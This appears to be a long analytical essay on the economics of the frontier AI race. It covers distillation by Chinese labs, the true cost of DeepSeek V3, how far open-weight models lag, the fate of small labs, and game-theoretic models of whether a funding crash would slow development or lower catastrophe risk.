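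Suppose a lab tries ten ideas at $20 million each and one of them works. A follower that learns which one worked can spend $20 million instead of $200 million. It might read about the idea in a paper, hire someone who worked on it or guess it from how the leader's model behaves. In practice the saving is smaller, because the follower still has to get the idea working on its own systems. MiniMax and Z.ai, like OpenAI, use most of their R&D compute for work other than final training runs.

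Distillation saves money in a different way, because the leader's model supplies the training examples. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used these to improve an Alibaba model, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters investigation.

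Companies have done this on a much larger scale. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models, which Epoch AI thinks may have contained 100 billion tokens, or word fragments. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for the output of its mid-priced models in 2025, so that much text would cost $1.5 million. It is less than 1 percent of the text used to train a large model, but followers use it in the later stages of training, when a small amount of good material can teach a model a lot.

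When a model is trained on a stronger model's answers, its performance depends heavily on its size and on the difficulty of the test. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students. A model with 32 billion weights that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9 percent. Much of that gap disappeared on an easier set of mathematics problems, where the smallest model scored 83.9 percent and R1 scored 97.3 percent.

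Epoch AI estimates, on what it admits is patchy evidence, that distillation can let a follower get several times as much out of its compute. That would not close a tenfold gap, and Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Leaders also read published methods, which limits how much those methods help followers catch up. Even a company that fully understood a new model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own, and by then the leader would have made further progress.

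### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which it built on V3, a month later. Both performed close to the best American models on many tests, and newspapers widely reported that V3 had cost $5.6 million. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, partly because investors thought frontier AI might no longer need so many chips.

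The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies the hours DeepSeek's Nvidia H800 chips spent training V3 by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
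| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would have taken about eight weeks. Its report says the cost total excludes earlier research and test runs, so it didn't mislead anyone who read that statement. *How DeepSeek Did It* points out that the total also leaves out salaries, data and failed training runs. In *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, published on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert blames the public reaction for the misunderstanding.

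If final training runs took the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, developing V3 would have used between $25 million and $58 million of compute. A newcomer would also have needed the 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each, not including the buildings and networking.

DeepSeek's price per calculation was ordinary. Training takes about six operations for each active weight and each token. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed

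6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

At $225 million for 10²⁶ operations, as in the earlier example, the run would cost about $7.4 million, somewhat more than DeepSeek reported.

DeepSeek's V3 outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier, with about one-eleventh of the training operations. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, but Llama needed more operations because it uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token. Meta had far more money than DeepSeek, but in this case the money did not give it better methods.

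R1 cost another $294,000, as DeepSeek revealed when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on the model in September 2025 (Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*). Epoch AI puts R1's training compute, including V3's, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. But OpenAI had already released o1, so DeepSeek did not have to find out whether a reasoning model was worth building.

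### How far behind followers are now

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a public closed model reached a given score and the day a major open-weight model with that score became available. The scores come from an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on November 4, 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier.

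By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and R1 was 130 days behind at its release in 2025, so the figures don't show a clear trend.

Amazon is one of the largest spenders on AI, and its model is about three months behind one from a much smaller Chinese company. The lag of open-weight models is therefore a poor measure of how much a small budget holds a developer back. Moonshot's shortage of compute was more visible in its sales. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it didn't have enough chips for its customers. Releasing the weights let other companies run the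 model on their own chips.

Other estimates of the lag run from three months to ten, partly because they test different skills. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. In October it found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

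The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes without meaning to, and Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are especially prone to this. Private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

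In another analysis, Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A few months without any releases can change such numbers a good deal.

All these figures give the age of the closed model that the follower has just matched. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, this is easier to measure than how long the follower will need to match today's best model. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of the tasks they can complete. With closed models doubling their task length every 5.5 months, they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. When closed models can handle 12-hour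 tasks, open models can handle tasks of about 7 hours, and five and a half months later the lengths are 24 and about 14 hours.

Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. This is the most important gap in the data for a race to AGI, because a lab that builds AGI might use it internally for months before selling it.

### The dispute over distillation

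In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes intermediaries that hid customers' identities and premium subscriptions that teams of developers shared. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

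China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. In the state-run *Global Times* article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) add that the agencies published no evidence. They also repeat the ministry's claim that many US companies have distilled Chinese models.

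Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open-weight models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). But Chinese companies offered those models for download, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. The ministry's comparison is therefore stronger as a point about technique than as a defense of breaking a supplier's terms.

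How much of the followers' progress came from distillation matters more to the economics of the race than who broke which terms. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The agencies' list of models raises a problem for the stronger claim. They write that DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and others to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, R1 in January 2025 and updates to them in March and May, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on combining DeepSeek's models. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in late May 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek may have used their answers to train later versions, but not the original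 V3 and R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025. Only older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could have helped with those. DeepSeek has denied that R1's success depended on rivals' outputs.

The timing is also tight for Kimi K3. The agencies report that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Raschka dates Fable 5's public release to around June 9, 2026, and K3's unveiling to July 17. Five and a half weeks is enough to refine an existing model but hardly enough to train one of that size from scratch.

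Distillation may matter most in this last stretch. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that it cheaply covers the final distance between a strong model and a nearly frontier one, and that Chinese labs also have excellent researchers and substantial compute. Sequoia has its own interests as an AI investor, but the argument fits the dates and Epoch AI's estimates. A student model can quickly learn to imitate a teacher's answers, but to reason well on unfamiliar problems it also needs a lot of practice by trial and error, which its developer has to pay for. Distillation therefore seems to be one factor among several, though it could well be the largest for a company a few months behind.

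### Whether followers could continue alone

If the leaders stopped spending, followers could keep copying for a while, because they could still query the models already on the market and read the published methods. After that, they would have to make their own discoveries.

A developer that stays a steady distance behind the leader shows very little about how well it would do without anyone to follow. Suppose a follower stays four months behind, progressing partly through its own research and partly by copying, which contributes less as the gap shrinks. If its own research alone would move it forward at 40 percent of the leader's pace, and the leader stopped, the follower would catch up in about six months and then continue at 40 percent of the leader's old pace. If its own research were worth only 10 percent, catching up would take about ten months, and its progress would then slow to a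 tenth of the leader's old pace.

DeepSeek's inventions suggest that the share is well above zero for the best followers. V3 stores what it has read in a compressed form that takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, which makes it much cheaper to run. But Epoch AI points out that modern language models, reasoning models and the rules for scaling up language models came from Google and OpenAI. DeepSeek's best-known methods made an existing kind of model cheaper. Companies with few chips have a strong reason to look for such savings, but much less opportunity to test ideas that help only at large scale.

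SemiAnalysis describes a repeated pattern in which a leader jumps ahead and open-weight developers catch up. Its combined score for four tests was 39.9 for Llama 2 and 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o, but OpenAI had by then released o1, and open-weight developers had to catch up again. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

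Leaders could cause the same trouble without cutting their budgets, by keeping their best models to themselves or selling them only to selected customers. Doing so would reduce their revenue, so it would be hard for a lab that needs customers to pay for its chips. Followers have to earn money too. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-term path of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

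If the leaders stopped, followers would probably continue, since cheaper chips and better methods would bring today's frontier within their budgets. But they would have far less to copy beyond that frontier, so their low costs are weak evidence that a race to AGI could run at the same pace on small budgets. Those low costs are better evidence that a leader cannot keep a product lead for long, which matters to investors who expect the first company to keep most of the profit.

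### The bet on a new idea

Ilya Sutskever helped start the current AI boom in 2012 by co-creating AlexNet, an image classifier that far outperformed its competitors. He later co-founded OpenAI and led its research. In 2024 he left to found Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which set out to build superintelligence without selling other products first.

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that until about 2020, AI researchers tried many ideas on small computers. Then they found that larger networks and more data reliably gave better results, and companies invested in scale because it was safer than investing in research. Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI. Models still learn much less from each example than people do, and he thought that fixing this would take a new idea. He expected the field to return to research, now with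 big computers.

Such an idea might not need the biggest computer. Sutskever noted that AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips and that the experiments behind the transformer used no more than 64. He also argued that the leaders' budgets exaggerate their advantage in research, because much of their compute serves customers and the rest is split among many projects. SSI had raised $3 billion by then and could concentrate it on one approach.

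Those examples support half of his case. A small lab can discover that a design works, as the transformer's inventors did. But the transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a rich lab that learned of a similar idea would get more out of it than the small lab that found it. The small lab would have to keep the idea secret until it could raise enough money to use it. The transformer's inventors worked at Google, which published the design, and OpenAI built GPT on it.

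The budget comparison has also become less favorable to SSI. If SSI spent $1 billion a year, half of it on compute, its compute budget would have been about an eighth of what Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025. By late 2026, the same $500 million would be about 2 percent of Anthropic's annual spending on R&D compute. Anthropic uses most of its compute for research, so the argument that the leaders' compute mostly goes to customers doesn't apply to it.

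In the raffle, a lab that spends $1 billion against three rivals with $50 billion each has a 0.7 percent chance of winning. If the lab alone had an idea that made it 50 times as efficient, its chance would be 25 percent. Investors valued SSI at $32 billion in 2025, which makes sense if they gave SSI slightly more than a 3 percent chance of winning a $1 trillion prize. They did not need to think success was likely or to see any revenue. SSI had released no product by the time of the interview.

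Other researchers have raised money on similar hopes. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. Three months later it released Tinker, a service for adapting open-weight models, and Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, lists the company's Inking 2 Small among the new models of late 2026. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models in the United States. AMI Labs, the startup of former Meta scientist Yann LeCun, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build models that learn how the physical world behaves.

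These private companies don't publish full accounts, so outsiders know much more about what they have raised than what they have spent. Their budgets are small only compared with the leaders'. SSI's $3 billion is more than eight times what MiniMax and Z.ai together reported spending on R&D compute in a year. If a few billion dollars were enough to follow the leaders, these labs could easily afford it, but they have chosen a goal whose cost nobody knows.

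Developers with small budgets also have to keep their staff. Meta offered to buy SSI in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, it hired his co-founder and chief executive, Daniel Gross. Thinking Machines lost one co-founder to Meta that year and two more to OpenAI in January 2026. A lab whose main asset is a few people's ideas is vulnerable to a rival that can offer those people more money and more chips.

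### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Three earlier startups had respected founders and ambitious plans. In 2024, each lost its leaders to a richer company, which paid to license the startup's technology without buying the startup.

| | Raised | Where the founders went | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | about $1.5 billion | Microsoft, March 2024, with most of the staff | reportedly $650 million |
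| Adept | about $415 million | Amazon, June 2024, with much of the staff | reportedly enough to repay investors |
| Character.AI | about $190 million | Google, August 2024, with about a fifth of the staff | reportedly $2.7 billion |

Adept was building agents that could operate office software, and it trained its own models for them. Lack of money seems to best explain why it gave up training them. When it announced its deal with Amazon, Adept said that continuing with this plan would have meant devoting a lot of attention to raising money for models. Its remaining staff would concentrate on the agents. A company with a larger budget could have done both, although Adept might also have managed if its agents had sold well enough to attract investors.

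Inflection had raised $1.3 billion, from Microsoft and Nvidia among others, nine months before its founders left, so it was not obviously out of money. Less than two weeks before they left, it announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40 percent of the training compute. But Pi, its friendly chatbot, had perhaps a million daily users and hardly any revenue, while ChatGPT had many more users and a paid version. Inflection would have needed several more rounds of funding to keep up, and investors had little reason to provide them. Mustafa Suleyman, its chief executive, also got an attractive job running Microsoft's consumer AI business.

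About 20 million people a month talked to Character.AI's invented characters, but after the Google deal the company stopped training large models of its own. Dominic Perella, its interim chief executive, told the Financial Times that the cost of frontier models had become very hard to finance even for a well-funded startup. But the company had given another reason in August. When it started, it had to train its own models because there were few others to use. By 2024 it could build on good models from other developers, so training its own was no longer worth the cost.

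The buyers also had reasons beyond the startups' weakness. Google paid about 14 times what Character.AI had raised in total, which suggests that the startup's founders could have found more funding if they had wanted to stay independent. One of the founders, Noam Shazeer, had helped invent the transformer at Google and left in 2021 after the company declined to release a chatbot he had worked on. By 2024 Google badly wanted chatbots and had far more compute to offer him. Licensing deals were also faster than acquisitions, which competition authorities might have blocked.

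Like Inflection, Anthropic had no parent company and spent far more than it earned. But it raised billions from Amazon and Google in 2023 and 2024 and remained independent, and its models attracted paying customers, particularly programmers. Belief in AGI was not enough by itself to sustain a startup, and Inflection's experience shows that a billion dollars was not enough either. A lack of customers often causes a lack of money, so it is hard to separate the two in these cases.

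After their startups gave up the race, the founders mostly kept working on the same problem with other companies' chips. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models. David Luan, Adept's chief executive, went on to run an AGI research lab at Amazon, and in late 2025 Suleyman set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft.

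## What a shortage of money for everyone would change

When Inflection, Adept and Character.AI dropped out of the race in 2024, richer companies were eager to hire their founders. An industry-wide shortage would leave fewer rich companies, and they could be choosier about whom they hired. The autumn 2026 squeeze mostly hit neoclouds. Suppose a shortage spread to most AI companies and lasted three years, while the labs still believed that the first AGI would be worth trillions.

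### From canceled orders to cheap chips

New orders would fall first, because buyers haven't committed to them yet. The number of running chips would keep growing for another year or so, because many data centers are already under construction and lenders have promised the money to finish them.

Weak borrowers would fail next. A neocloud that can't replace an old loan may default even though its machines still work, and whoever takes them over has little reason to switch them off. Epoch AI's figures put the operating cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $0.9 billion a year. OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 900,000 H100s per gigawatt at the end of 2025, so the operating cost is about 11 cents per chip-hour. An owner who bought the site cheaply out of bankruptcy would rather rent its chips at 50 cents an hour than leave them idle, even if the previous owner needed $2 an hour to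 repay its loans.

Rents might not fall right away, because a halt to construction pushes them up as long as customers want more compute than there is. They would fall once the labs rented less, since labs are among the largest renters and some use most of their compute for research. If rents fell to $1 per chip-hour, the $225 million training run would cost about $112 million.

Labs with long contracts would gain the least from lower rents. Anthropic, for example, would keep paying the old prices unless its suppliers agreed to renegotiate, while a startup could sign a new lease at the lower price. With $500 million a year, the startup could rent about 28,500 H100s around the clock at $2 an hour, or 57,000 at $1. Researchers with cheap chips and no investors pressing them for products might try designs that the big labs had neglected. A crash could therefore speed up some kinds of research,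 at least until the chips wore out or became obsolete and nobody paid to replace them.

Labs with no profitable parent and too few customers would then have to merge or leave the race. Their researchers and half-finished data centers would go to whoever still had cash, probably at a discount.

### How much compute the survivors would have

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of AI compute, estimates that on an optimistic projection, the largest models of 2031 would use 200 to 400 times as much training compute as the models in use when Nesov wrote. By the same estimate, a burst bubble might cut that by up to two thirds, to about 70 to 130 times as much.

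If compute grows 200- to 400-fold over five or six years, it roughly triples every year. A threefold loss would therefore cause a delay of only about one year, and the models of 2031 would have about the compute that the optimistic projection gives to the models of 2030.

Nesov doesn't expect a larger loss, because a single company could sustain this much training on its ordinary revenue. It would need two to four gigawatts for training by 2030 and about as much to serve customers. Revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion a year should cover that, and Nesov thought $50 billion was a conservative guess for the leading model company's revenue in 2030. Google had already spent similar amounts on data centers for years. Surviving companies could also take over the researchers and nearly finished sites of companies that failed.

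The industry has since come close to these figures. When Nesov made the estimate, OpenAI was projecting about $20 billion of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year, and forecasters expected both companies to have five or six gigawatts by the end of that year. But a crash that began with customers leaving would remove some of the revenue the estimate depends on. If Anthropic lost half its sales, its revenue would fall below the $40 billion. The estimate also concerns the best-funded survivor, so it is little help in predicting how many labs would still be competing.

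### When everyone slows and when only some do

A shortage of money that cuts every lab's research resembles an agreement to slow down together, while one that cuts research only at labs without rich parent companies is more like one lab holding back alone. Gan compares these two kinds of restraint in the scenario that takes 18 months at full speed.

Three labs each choose what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to a commercial prize by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Going slower lowers that risk by leaving more time for safety research, but each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and it also wants to be ahead. The labs end up spending half their compute on making AI more capable, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 75 percent figure from the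 AI Futures Project's scenario rather than estimating it.

The table shows what happens if a limit on research binds one lab or all three. The completion times follow from Gan's formula.

| Limit on research share | Rivals' share if the limit binds one lab | Rivals finish in | All finish in, if the limit binds everyone | Catastrophe, one lab limited | Catastrophe, all limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
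| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 28 months | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 33 months | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 20 months | 69 months | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, one lab almost stops its research, but its rivals finish only two months later than they otherwise would. The 0.06 percent limit is the one the labs would choose if they had to pick a common share. When only one lab follows it, the risk falls 27 percent as much as when every lab does.

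A funding shortage that crippled one of three leading labs would thus barely delay AGI in this model. The effect could be larger if the lab closed. With two labs, Gan finds that research falls to 11 percent of compute, the period lengthens to about 28 months and the risk drops to 53 percent. This assumes that two labs create the same total danger as three at a given research share, so each remaining lab takes into account half of the danger it adds rather than a third. If each lab instead carries a fixed danger of its own, the remaining labs have nearly as much reason to hurry as before.

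### Why a shortage is not an agreement

Gan's limit applies to the share of its compute that a lab uses for research. A shortage of money reduces the lab's total compute, but the lab still decides how to use what is left.

Gan takes the growth of compute as given and doesn't model a shortage, but we can work out a simple one from the equations. Suppose all three labs lose half their compute on the first day. Progress depends on the research share multiplied by the amount of compute, so a lab could make up the whole loss by raising its share from 50 to 100 percent. The prize and the danger are the same as before, so the labs would want to do this. They have to keep 5 percent for safety, which limits research to 95 percent, so they finish in 18.3 months instead of 18, a delay of about nine days.

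A shortage affects labs in the model so little because they earn nothing from customers and lose nothing by abandoning them. A real lab that is short of money would more likely move chips from research to paying customers. Meta or Google could behave more like the labs in the model, since either could take chips from less urgent uses and live on its other income for a while. The same shortage might therefore lower the effort share at poorer labs and raise it at richer ones, so it looks less like a common slowdown.

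Delay is also useful only if it produces safety research. In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates over time, and half of this learning needs no compute of its own. If all safety learning stopped, slowing down would only leave the world exposed for longer to systems that were no safer, and even labs acting together would choose full speed. An agreement can protect safety budgets, but a funding shortage does not, and a lab looking for savings may cut safety work because it brings in no revenue.

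No one decides when a shortage ends, either. One impressive product could bring investors back within weeks. Labs could then move chips from serving customers back to research almost at once, though new data centers would take much longer. A lab that pauses voluntarily while its compute keeps growing can resume at a faster pace than before. Labs would have fewer chips available after a shortage, so research might speed up less abruptly than after a pause.

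### Stopping only if the other side stops

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," Hassabis said. Dario Amodei agreed but doubted anyone could enforce such a pause.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) explains when two companies with these preferences would stop. In the model, each company advances at a steady speed until it stops for good. A company earns more as it advances and less as its rival does. Progress by the leading company can set off a disaster that ends all profits. If both stop, that danger ends and they keep earning money from what they have built.

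Suppose another month of development would raise a company's future profits by 3 percent but carry a 4 percent chance of disaster. If its rival has stopped, the company should stop too. If the rival keeps going, its progress creates the same danger, so stopping would only put the company behind. If the chance of disaster were 2 percent, the company would continue whatever the rival did.

If each company can immediately see the other stop, neither races past the point where the danger outweighs the gain. A company that stops there knows its rival will notice and, with nobody left to race, stop too. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may race until the disaster happens. Faster news helps, although each company would still prefer to stop second. Both companies also race to disaster if each thinks its rival is fairly likely to be the kind that never stops.

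A funding crisis may provide some of the missing information. Defaults, canceled leases and securities filings are public, and a lab can't easily fake losing its lenders. But its rivals learn only that it has less money, not whether it would stop by choice. They know it may return to the race, and they can't see what it does with the chips it still has.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which companies can slow down, pause and speed up again. Disaster is possible only when the most advanced AI is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research improves. The companies race if the danger is low and hold back without government force if it is high enough. In between, either outcome is possible. Patience and faster safety progress both favor restraint. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies hide their progress until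 a product comes out, because a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone can respond.

A shortage affects several of these conditions. Suppose capability advances 10 points a month and safety 4, so the gap between them grows by 6. If a shortage halves only capability progress, the gap grows by 1 point a month, and if it halves both, by 3. A lab that needs cash by next quarter will also be less patient, which in this model favors racing. So a shortage helps most if it slows capability research much more than safety research and leaves the labs solvent.

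### Smaller budgets or fewer firms

A crash would shrink the labs' budgets and reduce the number of labs, and these changes can affect safety differently. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by the economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, studies both.

Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed, which makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Larger budgets bring AGI sooner however many firms there are, but their effect on risk depends on that number. Below a critical number of firms, building AGI has a positive expected value for them, and more resources make it safer. Above it, the expected value is negative but the firms race anyway, and more resources make AGI more dangerous. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, Dziuda explains that firms still race because a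 catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

A simplified race of the same kind suggests why the sign changes. When a firm spends on speed, it becomes more likely to beat its rivals, and AGI arrives sooner. The earlier arrival is a reason to hurry if AGI is good for the firm on balance, and a reason to hold back if AGI is bad for it. Both reasons weaken when the industry has plenty of resources, because AGI will come fairly soon anyway. A firm that benefits from AGI then has less need to hurry and can put more into safety, while a firm that is harmed by AGI has less reason to hold back.

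The table uses made-up numbers to show results for such a race. Every firm loses as much from a disaster as a safe AGI is worth to the winner, and the chance of disaster is half the share that the winner put into speed. A firm with a full budget would take ten years on average to build AGI if it spent everything on speed, and firms discount the future by 10 percent a year.

| Risk of disaster when AGI arrives | Two firms | Three firms | Five firms |
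|---|---|---|---|
| Full budgets | 23.2% | 25.0% | 27.3% |
| Half budgets | 23.9% | 25.0% | 26.7% |

Whether a shortage of money makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on the number of firms, and the critical number is three. Halving every budget makes AGI slightly more dangerous with two firms and slightly less dangerous with five. In both cases, it roughly doubles the wait for AGI.

The number of firms matters more than their budgets in this example. If three of the five firms fail and the other two keep their old budgets, the risk falls from 27.3 to 23.2 percent. If the five merge into two and pool their money, it falls to 22.1 percent. A shortage that leads to failures and mergers could therefore make the race safer, even if smaller budgets alone would make it slightly riskier. Different assumptions would change the size of these effects and the critical number, and nobody knows whether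 the real industry is above or below that number.

Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. A crash would reduce the number of competitors without supporting those that remain.

### Did the calls to slow down suit labs short of money?

In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier," or slowing the development of AI capabilities until safety research and institutions caught up. Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the idea, and several commentators pointed out that a slowdown might also help the labs financially.

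EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* argued that a pause would let overstretched labs recover and concentrate on profits. A pause might also delay stricter laws, keep out smaller competitors through expensive safety standards and give labs a respectable explanation if models stopped improving. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggested that spending billions to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) accepted that the proposal might be sincere but argued that the extra time would help the labs strategically.

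These arguments show that labs could benefit, but as Hsiao noted at the time, public evidence doesn't establish that they spoke up to save money.

The benefit itself proves little, because both rich and poor labs in the raffle have a reason to welcome a common spending limit. A lab worried about a catastrophe would ask for the same limit. In the UChicago Harris summary, Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support industry-wide rules because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

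A shortage of money doesn't explain Anthropic's behavior well, because Anthropic had plenty of cash that autumn and slightly increased its compute commitments in November. A shortage is a more plausible explanation for OpenAI, which lowered its fundraising target, but a lab under financial pressure can also be sincerely worried.

The agreement that followed gave neither company much relief. On September 29, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Gan notes that it is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

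A slowdown could also directly improve a lab's finances. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that labs disclose how they use their compute, have an auditor verify the disclosures, and shift some compute away from capabilities research. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute, while the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent and the share for safety and other non-capabilities research rises from 4 to 11 percent. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion in capabilities by about a year.

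A lab with customers waiting would earn more under this plan than it does by racing. A shortage of money would also push the lab to move chips from research to customers, but it would have no obligation to give any of them to safety, and no auditor would check.

### Whether a crash would help China

President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, EconoTimes reported. The same worry applies to a crash. If American investors stopped funding AI while China's government kept paying for it, the United States would slow down alone, and a one-sided slowdown achieves little in Gan's model. Chinese developers might need less money, since they have stayed within months of the American frontier on much smaller budgets. A crash might also hurt American labs more, because they have signed contracts on the assumption of years of rapid growth.

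One objection is that some Chinese developers, such as Moonshot, are short of chips as well as money, and a credit crisis in America would not remove the US restrictions on selling them more. The crisis might make chips cheap to rent, but export rules would determine whether Chinese companies could use them. Some Chinese developers are also exposed to investors. MiniMax and Z.ai sell shares in Hong Kong, where a global loss of confidence in AI would probably affect them too.

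Their costs are also low partly because they have someone to follow. If a crash halved the American pace, they could close much of the gap by copying, but to pull ahead they would have to make new discoveries faster than the Americans. If their own research ran at 40 percent of the old American pace, they would stay slightly behind. At 60 percent, they would catch up and then gain a month of progress at the old pace every ten months.

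A crash is also unlikely to stop all the American developers. Google and Meta could continue on their own profits, and the US government might fund others if it saw China catching up. The argument is most convincing for a long crash in which the Chinese government keeps spending and Chinese developers find enough chips. In a short crash, Chinese developers might narrow the gap for a year and then face American rivals with new funding.
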